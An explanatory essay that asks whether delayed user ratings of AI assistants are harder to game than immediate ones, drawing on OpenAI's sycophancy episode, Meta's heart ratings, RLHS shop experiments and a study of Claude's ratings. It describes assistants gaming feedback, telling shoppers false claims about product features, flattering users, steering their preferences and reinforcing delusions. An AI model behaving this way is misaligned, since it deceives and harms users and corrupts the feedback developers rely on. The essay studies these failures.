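# Are delayed user ratings harder or easier to game than immediate ones?

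## Immediate ratings, delayed ratings and what it means to game them

Users can rate AI assistants such as ChatGPT with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, a heart, or a score out of five. Companies use these ratings to compare versions of an assistant and sometimes to train the next one. Most ratings are immediate, which means the user gives them at the end of an exchange, before finding out what came of it. A delayed rating covers the same exchange, but the user gives it later. Researchers disagree about whether the delay makes a rating harder or easier to game. Gaming a rating means raising it without giving the user any more benefit.

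OpenAI had a problem with immediate ratings in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI had decided to act, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI regards that signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company's early assessment was that the thumbs data, together with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI gave no figure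 for how much the thumbs data contributed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes a blunter internal diagnosis, that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests before launch, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users also liked it in the A/B test, which gave different versions to different groups. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

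OpenAI proposed, in effect, to fix the problem by measuring user satisfaction later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. In August, it wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

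OpenAI already had a later measure, though, and it favored the same version as the thumbs ratings. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily to the sycophantic version. Affection for GPT-4o didn't wear off quickly either. Fortune (2026) reported that users protested when OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the model's retirement date, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day. Coming back is not a rating, and those users may have had good reasons, but it would be rash to assume that time alone corrects a flattered user's opinion.

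### From a thumbs-up to a training reward

The training method here is reinforcement learning. The developer gives the assistant a prompt, lets it write responses, scores them, and adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. The source of the score is called the reward signal, and developers usually combine several.

Most users never leave ratings, so user ratings need an extra step before they can serve as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta handled this for its chatbot, where about one message in a thousand received a heart. Meta assembled a million example conversations, some with a heart on the last response and most without, and trained a smaller model to estimate the probability that a given response would get one. It then used that estimate in place of the missing ratings. During training, the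 assistant wrote four candidate responses to a prompt, and the system kept the best-scoring one for it to learn from. Meta simultaneously trained the assistant with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which were based on the judgements of paid annotators.

Meta then tested the resulting versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. A moderate weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A heavier weight raised the rate of hearts by 28% and lowered the helpfulness score by 16%. The assistant also began saying "bye" more often. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. In the heavily weighted version, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in one case the assistant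 answered gibberish with repeated farewells.

That is gaming, although nobody intended it, because training increased something that correlated with hearts. But the 28% may not all be gaming. The responses also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer tone may be part of what users want.

Developers have reasons to keep using such ratings despite the risk. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that the ratings cost nothing to collect, that satisfied users are good for business, and that the ratings let a company tailor an assistant to each person. They also list short-sightedness among the causes of what they call "feedback gaming", because a user may approve of an answer before its bad effects appear.

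### The case for waiting

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an assistant can raise its immediate ratings by making users too optimistic. Much of an assistant's advice is only as good as its consequences, which a user who rates it on the spot hasn't seen yet. The user has to rate a prediction of them, and the assistant has just spent the conversation shaping that prediction. If the user instead rates the consequences after they arrive, nothing the assistant said beforehand can change what happened.

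Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel where half the rooms are quiet, and users would rate that advice 5 if they got a quiet room and 2 if they got a noisy one. Before the stay, a user with accurate expectations rates it 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5. If the assistant leaves the user 90% sure of getting a quiet room, the immediate rating rises to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, even though half the rooms are still noisy. After the stay, half the users give a 5 and half give a 2, so the delayed ratings average 3.5 whether or not the assistant was too optimistic.

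Liang and colleagues define foresight value as the benefit a user expects, given what the user believes after the conversation. Hindsight value instead uses an outcome from a source that the conversation cannot influence. A hindsight rating is therefore one that users give after they have experienced the outcome or been shown it. Such a rating need not be delayed. For example, the training method in *RLHS* shows raters a simulated outcome immediately.

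In a small field study, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated their chatbot conversations immediately and again about 44 hours later, producing 71 pairs of ratings. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. In interviews, participants attributed these changes more to trying or checking the advice than to the passing of time. One had emailed colleagues to assure them of a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it.

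That illustrates the hindsight argument, but with only eight people, and trust was the only one of five scales to show a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). The second rating was also not always a hindsight rating, because any incoming email that shared enough words with the conversation triggered it, whether or not the email concerned an outcome. Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that they cannot rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by knowledge nobody had when making it.

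The argument therefore requires both a delay and a revealed outcome, which is a consequence that the user has noticed, judged correctly and traced back to the assistant's advice. A guest knows whether the room was noisy, but someone who took advice on how to word a difficult letter to a sister may never learn what a different letter would have done.

### The case against waiting

The opposing argument contains two claims, and they are worth keeping apart because either could be true without the other.

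A user who rates an exchange weeks later rates a recollection of it, and recollections can change. Psychologists call it the misinformation effect when misleading information about an event changes what people later report remembering. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) explains, in its review of earlier work, that people are more likely to accept the misleading version if they don't notice that it conflicts with what they saw. A faded memory makes the conflict harder to notice. An assistant can supply the misleading information. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot asked witnesses misleading questions, and a week later 36.8% of the responses still reflected false memories. The witnesses were recalling a crime, and the researchers had set the chatbot up to mislead, so the study leaves open whether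 an assistant could as easily make people misremember how useful its advice was.

The other claim is that a delayed rating gives the assistant more opportunities to influence it. The user may talk to the assistant many more times before giving the rating, and each time the assistant could blame a bad result on something else, soothe the user, or change what the user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. Calming her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than nagging her about vegetables, so the assistant calms her. Alice ends up eating badly but sincerely content. Even with a perfect memory of what happened,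 she would give a high rating, although the outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

In a second example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and the first one an assistant shows him earns a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and each one after that earns +100. If the assistant's score is the sum over more than two steps, the best policy is to convert him. The assistant here gets a rating at every step instead of a single late one, but the same lesson applies. Influence that lowers the reward at first can raise the total if there is enough time to make up the loss. No simple rule about the length of the horizon follows, though, because shortening it can create incentives for other kinds of influence, according to the same paper.

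So far this claim rests more on theory than on experiment. Williams and colleagues expected manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over many steps improve, but their exploratory runs of up to ten steps were too unstable to show a significant increase over runs of one or two.

The claims are separate, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. The follow-up screen in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues showed users the original question and answer again, which should help if their memory has faded but would not have helped Alice.

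### Three intervals inside one delay

Two users who rate an assistant's advice after the same thirty days can differ in whether they have seen how the advice turned out and whether they have talked to the assistant since. Suppose one user bought a washing machine on the assistant's recommendation, found on day three that it was too wide for the kitchen, and has not opened the chat again. Another picked a pension fund on day one, won't know for decades whether it was a good choice, and discussed it with the assistant again the night before rating the advice.

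The word "delay" runs together three stretches of time:

- **From the advice to its visible consequence.** This took three days for the washing machine and will take decades for the pension. The hindsight argument applies only to a rating that comes after this interval has ended. Waiting beyond that point adds little, unless further consequences are still to come.
- **From the experience to a later contact.** Memory fades during this interval, so a misleading account that arrives at the end of it meets less resistance. The owner of the washing machine had no later contact at all.
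- **From the last contact to the rating.** For the pension it was one night. According to the research that Stille and colleagues summarise, misleading information has more effect when this gap is short and the gap before it was long.

The number of contacts during the delay also matters, and thirty days can include none or a hundred. OpenAI's return figures look more like the pension example than the washing machine example, because a day or so is too short for most consequences of flattery to show, and every return to ChatGPT is another contact.

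### Gaming gain and honest gain

One simple way to compare immediate and delayed ratings is to measure how much an assistant can inflate each without making the user better off. Call this amount the gaming gain. By this test, delayed ratings are harder to game if their gaming gain is lower.

But training also responds to the honest gain, which is how much the same rating rises when the assistant really does help more. If delaying the rating shrinks both gains, the pressure to game may still grow relative to the pressure to help.

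For example, a user might want help with a CV. The assistant can improve it, or leave it unchanged and call it outstanding. The figures below are invented and show the change in the average rating on a five-point scale.

| | Rated the same day | Rated a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming gain (praise for the old CV) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Honest gain (a better CV) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gaming gain divided by honest gain | 2 | 4 |

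After a month, some users have had rejections and think less of the praise, so praise raises the rating less than half as much as it did on the first day. In absolute terms, the late rating is much harder to inflate. But the gain from real help has shrunk by an even larger proportion, because hardly anyone who gets an interview can tell that a rewritten paragraph made the difference. Praise now raises the rating four times as much as help does, up from twice as much on the first day.

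The smaller absolute numbers offer little protection, because a developer can scale up a weak reward until it affects training. In a set-up like Meta's, which keeps the highest-scoring of four candidates, the order of the scores matters more than the gaps between them. Praise scoring 0.4 would be chosen over help scoring 0.1, just as it would if the scores were 1.0 and 0.5.

In the washing machine example, by contrast, a false assurance that the machine fits might gain 1.0 on the day of the advice and lose 1.5 once the machine is stuck in the kitchen doorway, while a correct measurement would keep its 0.5 or gain more.

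## Shoppers who see what they bought before they rate the assistant

Liang and colleagues simulated a situation close to that of the washing machine stuck in the doorway, and their experiments are the main evidence for the hindsight argument. A customer in an online shop wants a product with one particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop offers three televisions. The customer can see the prices in some scenarios but can never see which televisions have the feature, so they have to ask the assistant. The assistant has a list of each television's features, though the list sometimes doesn't specify one of them. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the three or leaves.

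A score called true utility records how well this went for the customer:

- 0 for buying nothing.
- −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature.
- 1 for buying a product that has it, if the customer doesn't mind about the price.
- If the customer does mind, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,000 when an $800 television would have done scores 0.8.

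The assistant can raise this score only by getting the customer to make a better purchase, but it can improve the customer's opinion of the conversation in other ways.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customer in training, and no people took part. It chatted with the assistant, decided what to buy and then judged the service. The assistants were two smaller Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The simulated customer visited two shops and picked the one with the better service, and each assistant learned from 10,000 of these choices. Ratings out of five measured the result after training.

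Liang and colleagues varied what the simulated customer knew when it made its choice. With immediate feedback, it knew only what the assistants had told it. With partial hindsight, it first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the television it had bought really had 8K resolution. With oracle hindsight, it received all the outcome information, including facts about the products it had not bought.

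In one of the published conversations, all three televisions in the shop had 4K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two of them had 8K, and the customer bought the cheaper of the two for $1,021, pleased to have saved $465. That purchase scores −1. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that none of the three had 8K, and the customer bought nothing, which scores 0.

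### What the training did

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. During PPO training, the assistant keeps writing new replies, and a reward model trained on the simulated customer's preferences scores them. Both columns run from −1 to 1, so a rating of 0.97 is about 4.9 out of 5.

| What the simulated customer knew | Rating | True utility |
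|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation (immediate feedback) | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, with outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Anyone who chose between these four assistants by their ratings would choose the worst one. Its utility was −0.71, while an assistant that advised every customer to buy nothing would have scored 0. Only a purchase without the required feature scores below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have made one. The assistant's ratings rose during training while its utility fell, so it learned this behavior there.

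More optimisation seems to have made the damage worse. Liang and colleagues also used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the assistant to a fixed set of recorded choices and needs no reward model. With immediate feedback, DPO's rating of 0.95 was almost the same as PPO's, but its utility of −0.51 was less negative than PPO's, probably because PPO lets the assistant keep finding new replies that score well on the reward model. With partial hindsight, both methods ended with a utility of 0.18.

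That 0.18 is low partly because some shops have nothing suitable to sell, and the best possible score there is 0. Partial hindsight also leaves the assistant one way to cheat. In a conversation that Liang and colleagues present as a failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but couldn't see the prices. Two dishwashers had such racks, one at $950 and one at $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that the $950 one was the only option that qualified, and the customer bought it. On seeing the dishwasher, the customer would confirm that its racks adjust but wouldn't learn about the cheaper one. The purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the assistant also said something false.

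This kind of cheating did little harm on average, since oracle hindsight, which prevents it, raised utility only from 0.18 to 0.24. Liang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that people predict consequences poorly, and that seeing only some of the facts matters less. That conclusion fits these shops, where one hidden feature determines most of the score and shoppers discover it when they buy. It would apply poorly to advice like the letter to a sister, where the user may never learn of the mistake from the outcome.

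The third row of the table matters in practice because a developer who trains an assistant for real use can't wait for millions of purchases to arrive, and exposing people to bad outcomes on purpose raises ethical problems. RLHS (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation) therefore uses a language model to simulate the probable outcomes. In the main runs, the large model that played the customer also simulated the outcomes. When Llama-2-7B simulated them for itself, it was less accurate, but utility was still positive, at 0.12.

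The reason Liang and colleagues give is that the simulator can run without seeing the conversation, so the assistant can't persuade it to be optimistic and has no incentive to try. But an assistant can still benefit from errors it doesn't influence. If the simulator always overrates one brand, the assistant gets higher ratings by recommending that brand. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if an evaluator's errors follow a pattern that a system can learn, a robustly capable system trained on that evaluator's feedback is guaranteed to generalise in undesirable ways. The gap between rating and utility widened from 0.23 to 0.37 with the weaker simulator, which fits this worry, although utility itself fell by only 0.06.

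Training in the shop also affected how the models did on other tasks. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise fabricated answers, Llama-3-8B got 57% of the question-answering items right before this training. It got 50%, about chance, after training on immediate feedback, and 58% after training with hindsight. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common falsehoods, showed the same pattern. Training on immediate feedback had apparently made the model worse at telling true from false in general.

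### Two hundred people

Liang and colleagues then tested a different pair of assistants on 200 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Both assistants were Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight, so the study doesn't directly check the −0.71 in the table above.

In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used one assistant and ten used the other. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chose questions from a short menu. The assistants had generated their replies beforehand. Participants then decided whether to buy a product and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, which gave the regret rate.

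| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Across the ten scenarios, the first assistant made false claims 80% of the time and the second never did, yet people's immediate ratings of the two were almost identical. Once people saw the outcome, the first assistant's rating fell by more than a point, while the second's did not fall.

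This supports the hindsight argument, but the misleading assistant got about the same immediate rating as the honest one, although the simulation might suggest it would do better. Its lead of 0.05 is negligible when individual ratings vary by about a point. These people's immediate ratings neither revealed the deception nor rewarded it. Training could still have rewarded it, because a customer who must choose between two shops can express a slight preference that a five-point scale would miss, and training amplifies slight preferences.

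Liang and colleagues tested whether the simulated customer chooses as people would in a separate study of ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer in all ten. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A simulated customer that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in eighteen.

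In the main study, Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005), so people who gave high ratings had usually done well. They found no significant correlation for the assistant trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47). An immediate rating can therefore be quite informative about an assistant that tells the truth, but it seems to stop being informative once an assistant has learned to maximise it. This is a problem for a company that wants to use the same thumbs-up button for both training and testing.

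The study tested many people on a small sample of what the assistants do. It used ten scenarios with replies prepared in advance, so people who asked the same assistant the same question in the same scenario read the same answer. The difference in hindsight ratings, for example, has a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸, but ten scenarios can't establish how often either assistant would mislead customers in other shops.

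The customers who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating. That is fair to an assistant that truthfully said the shop had nothing suitable, but it would also protect one that talked its customers out of a good purchase. Asking people the same question again after bad news also strongly hints that their answer should change.

### How much of the outcome a rater has to see

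Liang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, which divides time into steps. The user talks to the assistant until step k and then starts to act. Each later step t brings a reward r that depends on the state of the world s and the user's action a. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, each step's reward counts for 10% less than the previous step's.

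The hindsight value of what happens over the next N steps is the discounted sum of the rewards:

U = Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t), for t from k to k + N

The foresight value is the average of the same sum over the states of the world the user thinks possible when the conversation ends, so the assistant can raise it by changing the user's beliefs. The assistant can also influence the hindsight value, but only through what the user does next.

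A rater who sees N steps of the outcome misses everything that comes later. To find how far this can distort a comparison between two assistants, take the worst case, in which the two outcomes differ as much as possible at every step the rater doesn't see. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the difference at step t is at most γ^t (r_max − r_min). Adding up all the steps from N + 1 onwards gives a geometric series, and its sum is the bound on the error:

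γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, two outcomes can differ by at most 10 over the whole future. At N = 0, which Liang and colleagues treat as ordinary immediate feedback, the error can be as large as 9, so the rating guarantees almost nothing. The limit falls to about 1.09 at N = 20 and about 0.05 at N = 50.

The theorem uses this to derive which assistant the rater will prefer. It assumes the rater is Boltzmann-rational, a standard model of a person who usually picks the better option but makes more mistakes when the options are close. The probability of picking the first option is σ(β × difference), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β sets how reliably the rater notices differences.

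Suppose that β = 2 and one assistant is better than another by 0.5. A rater who saw the entire future would prefer the better assistant 73% of the time. By the theorem, a rater who sees 50 steps would prefer it between 71% and 75% of the time. For a rater who sees 20 steps, the range is 23% to 96%, so this rater could prefer the worse assistant most of the time.

These limits are worst cases. The shop is much easier because a single purchase settles everything that counts towards the customer's score, so one look at the product is enough. In other settings, the limits can make a short horizon look better than it is. They shrink quickly because γ = 0.9 gives the distant future almost no weight, whatever happens in it. Someone choosing a pension presumably has a γ close to 1. With γ = 0.99, the rater would need to see about 756 steps, instead of 50, before the possible error fell to 0.05.

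N measures how much of the outcome the rater sees, not how long the rater waits. A person who watches fifty simulated steps in one minute has the same N as a person who lives through them over fifty weeks, and the theorem treats their ratings as equally good.

It can do so because it assumes away the problems that come with waiting. In the January 2025 version, Liang and colleagues explicitly assume that a person "can accurately estimate all rewards received so far". The June version drops that sentence from its definition of hindsight value but defines the value as the true sum of the rewards, which amounts to the same assumption if the rating is supposed to match that sum. Under this assumption, an assistant can't exploit a rater's faded memory.

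The January version also assumes that the user's preferences stay constant. That excludes Bob, whom the assistant in Carroll and colleagues' example turned into a conspiracy theorist, and Alice, who became content with eating badly. The model has the user start acting only after the conversation ends and not return to the assistant before rating it. These assumptions are reasonable for someone buying a television, but together they prevent the model from testing either claim in the case against delayed ratings.

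The result in the example above depends on the rater remembering outcomes accurately. If one assistant is still better by 0.5, but the rater remembers the worse assistant's outcome as 0.6 better than it was, the rater prefers the worse assistant 55% of the time. Seeing 5,000 steps of the outcome instead of 50 doesn't help, because the error comes from the rater's memory rather than from how much of the outcome they saw.

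### No time to forget

In their first published abstract, for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, Liang and colleagues attributed the benefit to hindsight gained by "simply delaying human feedback". By January 2025, they had changed this to say that the benefit comes from basing feedback on observed consequences. The new wording describes their experiments better, because none of them included a meaningful delay.

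The simulated customer didn't have to remember its conversations with the two shops, because its instructions contained the full text. It could compare exactly what the assistant had said with what it had bought. The people in the human study did have to remember, but not for long. Half of them finished the study, including both ratings, in under 4 minutes and 54 seconds. Nobody talked to the assistant between the first rating and the second.

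The experimenters shortened or removed all three intervals inside a delay. They cut the wait for the consequence to a few minutes by telling shoppers what it was, left almost no time for memory to fade, and allowed no later contact.

The second rating differed from the first because people had learned something, not because time had passed. If a company could tell users straight away how things had turned out, it might get most of the benefit of hindsight without waiting. But the study can't show that a rating given a month later is harder to game, because it didn't test how what happens during a month might affect a rating.

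The customer who wanted 8K might still give the assistant a 5 after a month with the television. He may never have noticed that it is only 4K, or he may have complained to the assistant, which told him that there is hardly anything to watch in 8K and that he had got a bargain.

The experimenters also made sure that the outcome was fully revealed to every buyer. They told buyers, correctly, whether the product had the feature, and there was only one assistant to blame. They also instructed the simulated customer to give a 1 for misleading or incorrect information and a 5 for clear and accurate help. A real customer has no such instructions and may blame the manufacturer, or himself for not checking. If he talks to the assistant again, it could encourage him to blame them instead of the assistant.

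Liang and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, including their narrow task and simulated hindsight, and in January 2025 they called for work in other applications "with real human evaluators". They also note that the same outcome can be worth more to one person than to another, because people differ in their tastes, expertise and tolerance of risk, and they suggest adapting the simulated outcomes to each user. They understandably don't discuss forgetting or later conversations as limits, since they were trying to fix immediate feedback, not compare it with feedback given months later.

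### Work since then

Liang and colleagues published the final version in July 2026, in the *Findings* of the ACL conference on computational linguistics. It covers restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses as well as the shop, and reports that hindsight training helped in all three. This makes the result less likely to be specific to shopping. However, the restaurants and courses have the same structure as the shops, with eight listed attributes and a price for each option. A diner finds out fairly soon whether the fish was fresh, but a student may need a year or more to find out that a data science course doesn't provide the promised career support. The simulation skips that period, during which a student might forget the promise or hear a new account of it.

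Related work has mostly addressed other parts of the problem. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), largely the same team tested for indifference to the truth in the Llama models it had trained on immediate feedback, both in the shop and on other tasks. The team presents the results as further evidence that training on people's immediate preferences increases this indifference. This strengthens the case against immediate ratings but doesn't yet show that delayed ones are better.

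*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the word "hindsight" for a much quicker signal, the user's next message. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet, demands a yes or a no, gets a longer answer and complains. The method shows the model the complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its answer. Training then discourages the words that have become less likely. This requires no ratings or waiting, and it should work well when the user can see at once that something is wrong. The customer with the wrong television couldn't see that, so his next message would probably have been a thank-you.

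Two papers from August 2026 suggest that hardly anybody trains on the later judgements of real users. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for people's well-being, says that training still relies on preferences collected within a single session, because they are cheap and easy to optimise. Longer-term outcomes, it says, are rarely measured and hard to turn into a training signal. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) overstates the case when it says that existing reinforcement learning methods for language models consider only immediate preferences, since RLHS is a counterexample, though only with simulated outcomes. The paper also asks researchers to build datasets that track users' changing preferences over long periods. Such a dataset could include people who had forgotten what the assistant told them, or who had talked to it many times since. The shop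 experiments included neither group.

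## Thumbs ratings from Claude users who acted on what it said

In the shop experiments, the experimenters told every buyer whether the product had the right feature. Users of a real assistant usually have to work out for themselves how its advice turned out, and some ask the assistant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users gave Claude in *Who's in Charge?*. Claude is made by Anthropic, which employed two of the four researchers. Some of these users had already acted on Claude's advice and seen a real consequence when they rated it.

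### Distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions

The study examines how often an assistant weakens people's control over their own lives. Its example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The assistant distorts her beliefs if it leads her to think the forest is scrubland when endangered species live there. It distorts her value judgement if she knows the facts but it has pressed her into putting the economy first when she cares more about the environment. It distorts her action if she knows the facts and what she thinks, but is short of time and lets it write a public comment that doesn't express her view.

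A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or what she did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure distortion potential, or whether a conversation could have one of these effects. They compare it to a patient's dependence on a doctor, which makes harm possible even if the doctor does everything right. They count distortion as actualised only when the user's own words indicate that it happened.

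Claude also classified the conversations. A small version filtered out those irrelevant to the question, such as routine coding. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest for potential distortion, from none to severe, and checked those it graded moderate or severe for signs of actualised distortion. On 50 conversations that a person had also graded, Opus gave the same grade in 74% of cases and was within one grade in 96%.

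### The ratings

Sharma and colleagues used two sets of conversations. They measured how common distortion is in the first, a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 showed severe potential for distorted beliefs. Actualised distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.048% and of actions in 0.018%, and they found no actualised distortion of value judgements.

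The ratings come from a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users chose to rate between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of these a thumbs-up. Anthropic notes that the rated conversations probably over-represent both very good and very bad ones. In August 2025, about 1% of the rated interactions showed actualised distortion of beliefs, roughly twenty times the rate in the December sample.

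The paper charts the thumbs-up rate for each category, but its text gives only the direction of each difference. The middle column below shows what Opus had to find in a conversation to put it in that category.

| Category | What the conversation had to contain | Thumbs-up rate against 79.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, any of the three kinds | Signs that distortion could happen | Higher |
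| Actualised, beliefs | A false belief that the user had adopted, deepened, acted on or regretted | Higher |
| Actualised, value judgements | A value taken from Claude, and later regret or discomfort about it | Substantially lower |
| Actualised, actions | An action prompted by Claude, and regret, resentment or a sense that it wasn't the user's own judgement | Substantially lower |

The high ratings for potentially disempowering replies look like the problem OpenAI had with its thumbs data, but they may not all be the result of gaming. In one test conversation from the same paper, a tired user with a deadline hasn't eaten by one o'clock and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Two possible replies both tell the user to eat first, but one only gives orders, while the other ends by handing the decision back. The study counts only the first as disempowering, yet a hungry person might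 reasonably prefer it and be no worse off.

Anthropic's preference model, which scores replies during training, also scored the orders higher, at 0.84 versus −0.14. But when Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts, disempowering replies overall became neither much more nor much less common. Training on raw thumbs ratings might have had a worse effect, but the study didn't test this.

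### Why some bad outcomes don't lower the rating

The conversations in the December sample suggest why users might rate regretted actions and false beliefs so differently. In about 50 cases of distorted action, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to relatives, former partners or people they were attracted to. Some got into worse arguments, and others were rejected or blocked. According to one summary, they said "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". These users could see for themselves that the message had gone badly.

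In about 50 cases of distorted belief, users had become convinced of things like police surveillance, a vast property fraud or a romantic interest's hidden feelings. Many appeared to act on these beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. They lost money, damaged friendships and got into legal trouble. These consequences were at least as serious as being blocked. The users almost certainly noticed them, but most still expressed belief rather than regret.

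A false belief can lead users to misread the consequences of acting on it. In the most severe conversations about persecution, Claude treated technical glitches and ordinary events at work as proof of a plot, and users built theories that no event could contradict. Suppose such a user follows Claude's advice and accuses a colleague of spying, and the colleague stops speaking to him. If he decides, on his own or after asking Claude, that the silence is a sign of guilt, he may trust the advice more because of the damage it did.

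This user has noticed the consequence but hasn't judged it correctly or traced it to the advice, so it isn't a revealed outcome. A consequence can lead a user to correct a rating only if they can recognise it as bad without relying on the assistant's account. Waiting another month wouldn't necessarily help this user, because he may see more events that seem to confirm the plot.

Some users might have held on to such beliefs without the assistant's encouragement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard psychiatric definition of delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. The study found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the assistant's messages to 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them, but it had no comparison group of similar people who hadn't used a chatbot.

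Those 19 cases also show that such beliefs can end. Most of the logs came from people who had come to see their chatbot use as harmful, many of them through a support group, and they would presumably rate the same conversations badly now. But a study that recruits people who report harm will mostly miss people who still hold the beliefs.

Other people may notice the harm first. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm, 90 of which came from someone other than the user, mostly close relatives and partners. These accounts don't show that the users disagreed. Still, a partner who wasn't in the conversation can judge the damage without the assistant's version of events, and thumbs ratings don't include the partner's opinion.

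### How much the definitions explain

The low ratings for regretted actions result partly from how the category is defined. A user who sent Claude's message and was delighted with the result isn't counted as a case of distorted action, even if the message was very different from what she would have written. The category includes only people who complained, and people who have just complained tend to press thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues themselves attribute the low ratings to the signs of regret. This evidence doesn't support Anthropic's broader claim that users tend to rate these exchanges poorly once they appear to have acted on them.

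An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 people send a message that Claude wrote, and 85 of them would give it a thumbs-up before sending it. It goes well for 70 and badly for 30. If everyone rated it again afterwards, all 70 might give a thumbs-up along with 6 of the other 30, making the rate 76%, a fall of nine points. But if only five of the 30 return to complain, and one of those five gives a thumbs-up, the recorded rate for regretted actions would be 20%, an apparent fall of 65 points.

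The category for false beliefs has the opposite bias. Users can be counted in it for telling Claude "thanks for opening my eyes", and someone who has just said that is likely to press thumbs-up. The category also includes users who regretted a false belief, but there were evidently too few of them to bring the average below the baseline. So the difference in ratings between the categories partly reflects whether users complained or expressed gratitude.

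Opus also had to classify beliefs as true or false from the transcript alone. If a user's colleague really was hostile and Claude helped the user see it, the user had a good reason to give a thumbs-up.

The figure for value judgements deserves the least weight because the researchers looked for real examples on which to check that classifier and found none.

Timing may also explain some of the high ratings. The share of thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and signs of distortion became more common over the same period. The share averaged about 83% from June to October 2025, so a category made up mostly of conversations from those months would be about three points above the overall 79.8% even if its users rated exactly as everyone else did at the time. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects, but they don't describe checking whether it held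 across months. Timing can't explain the low ratings for regretted actions, because those actions also became more common in the later months, when ratings were higher overall.

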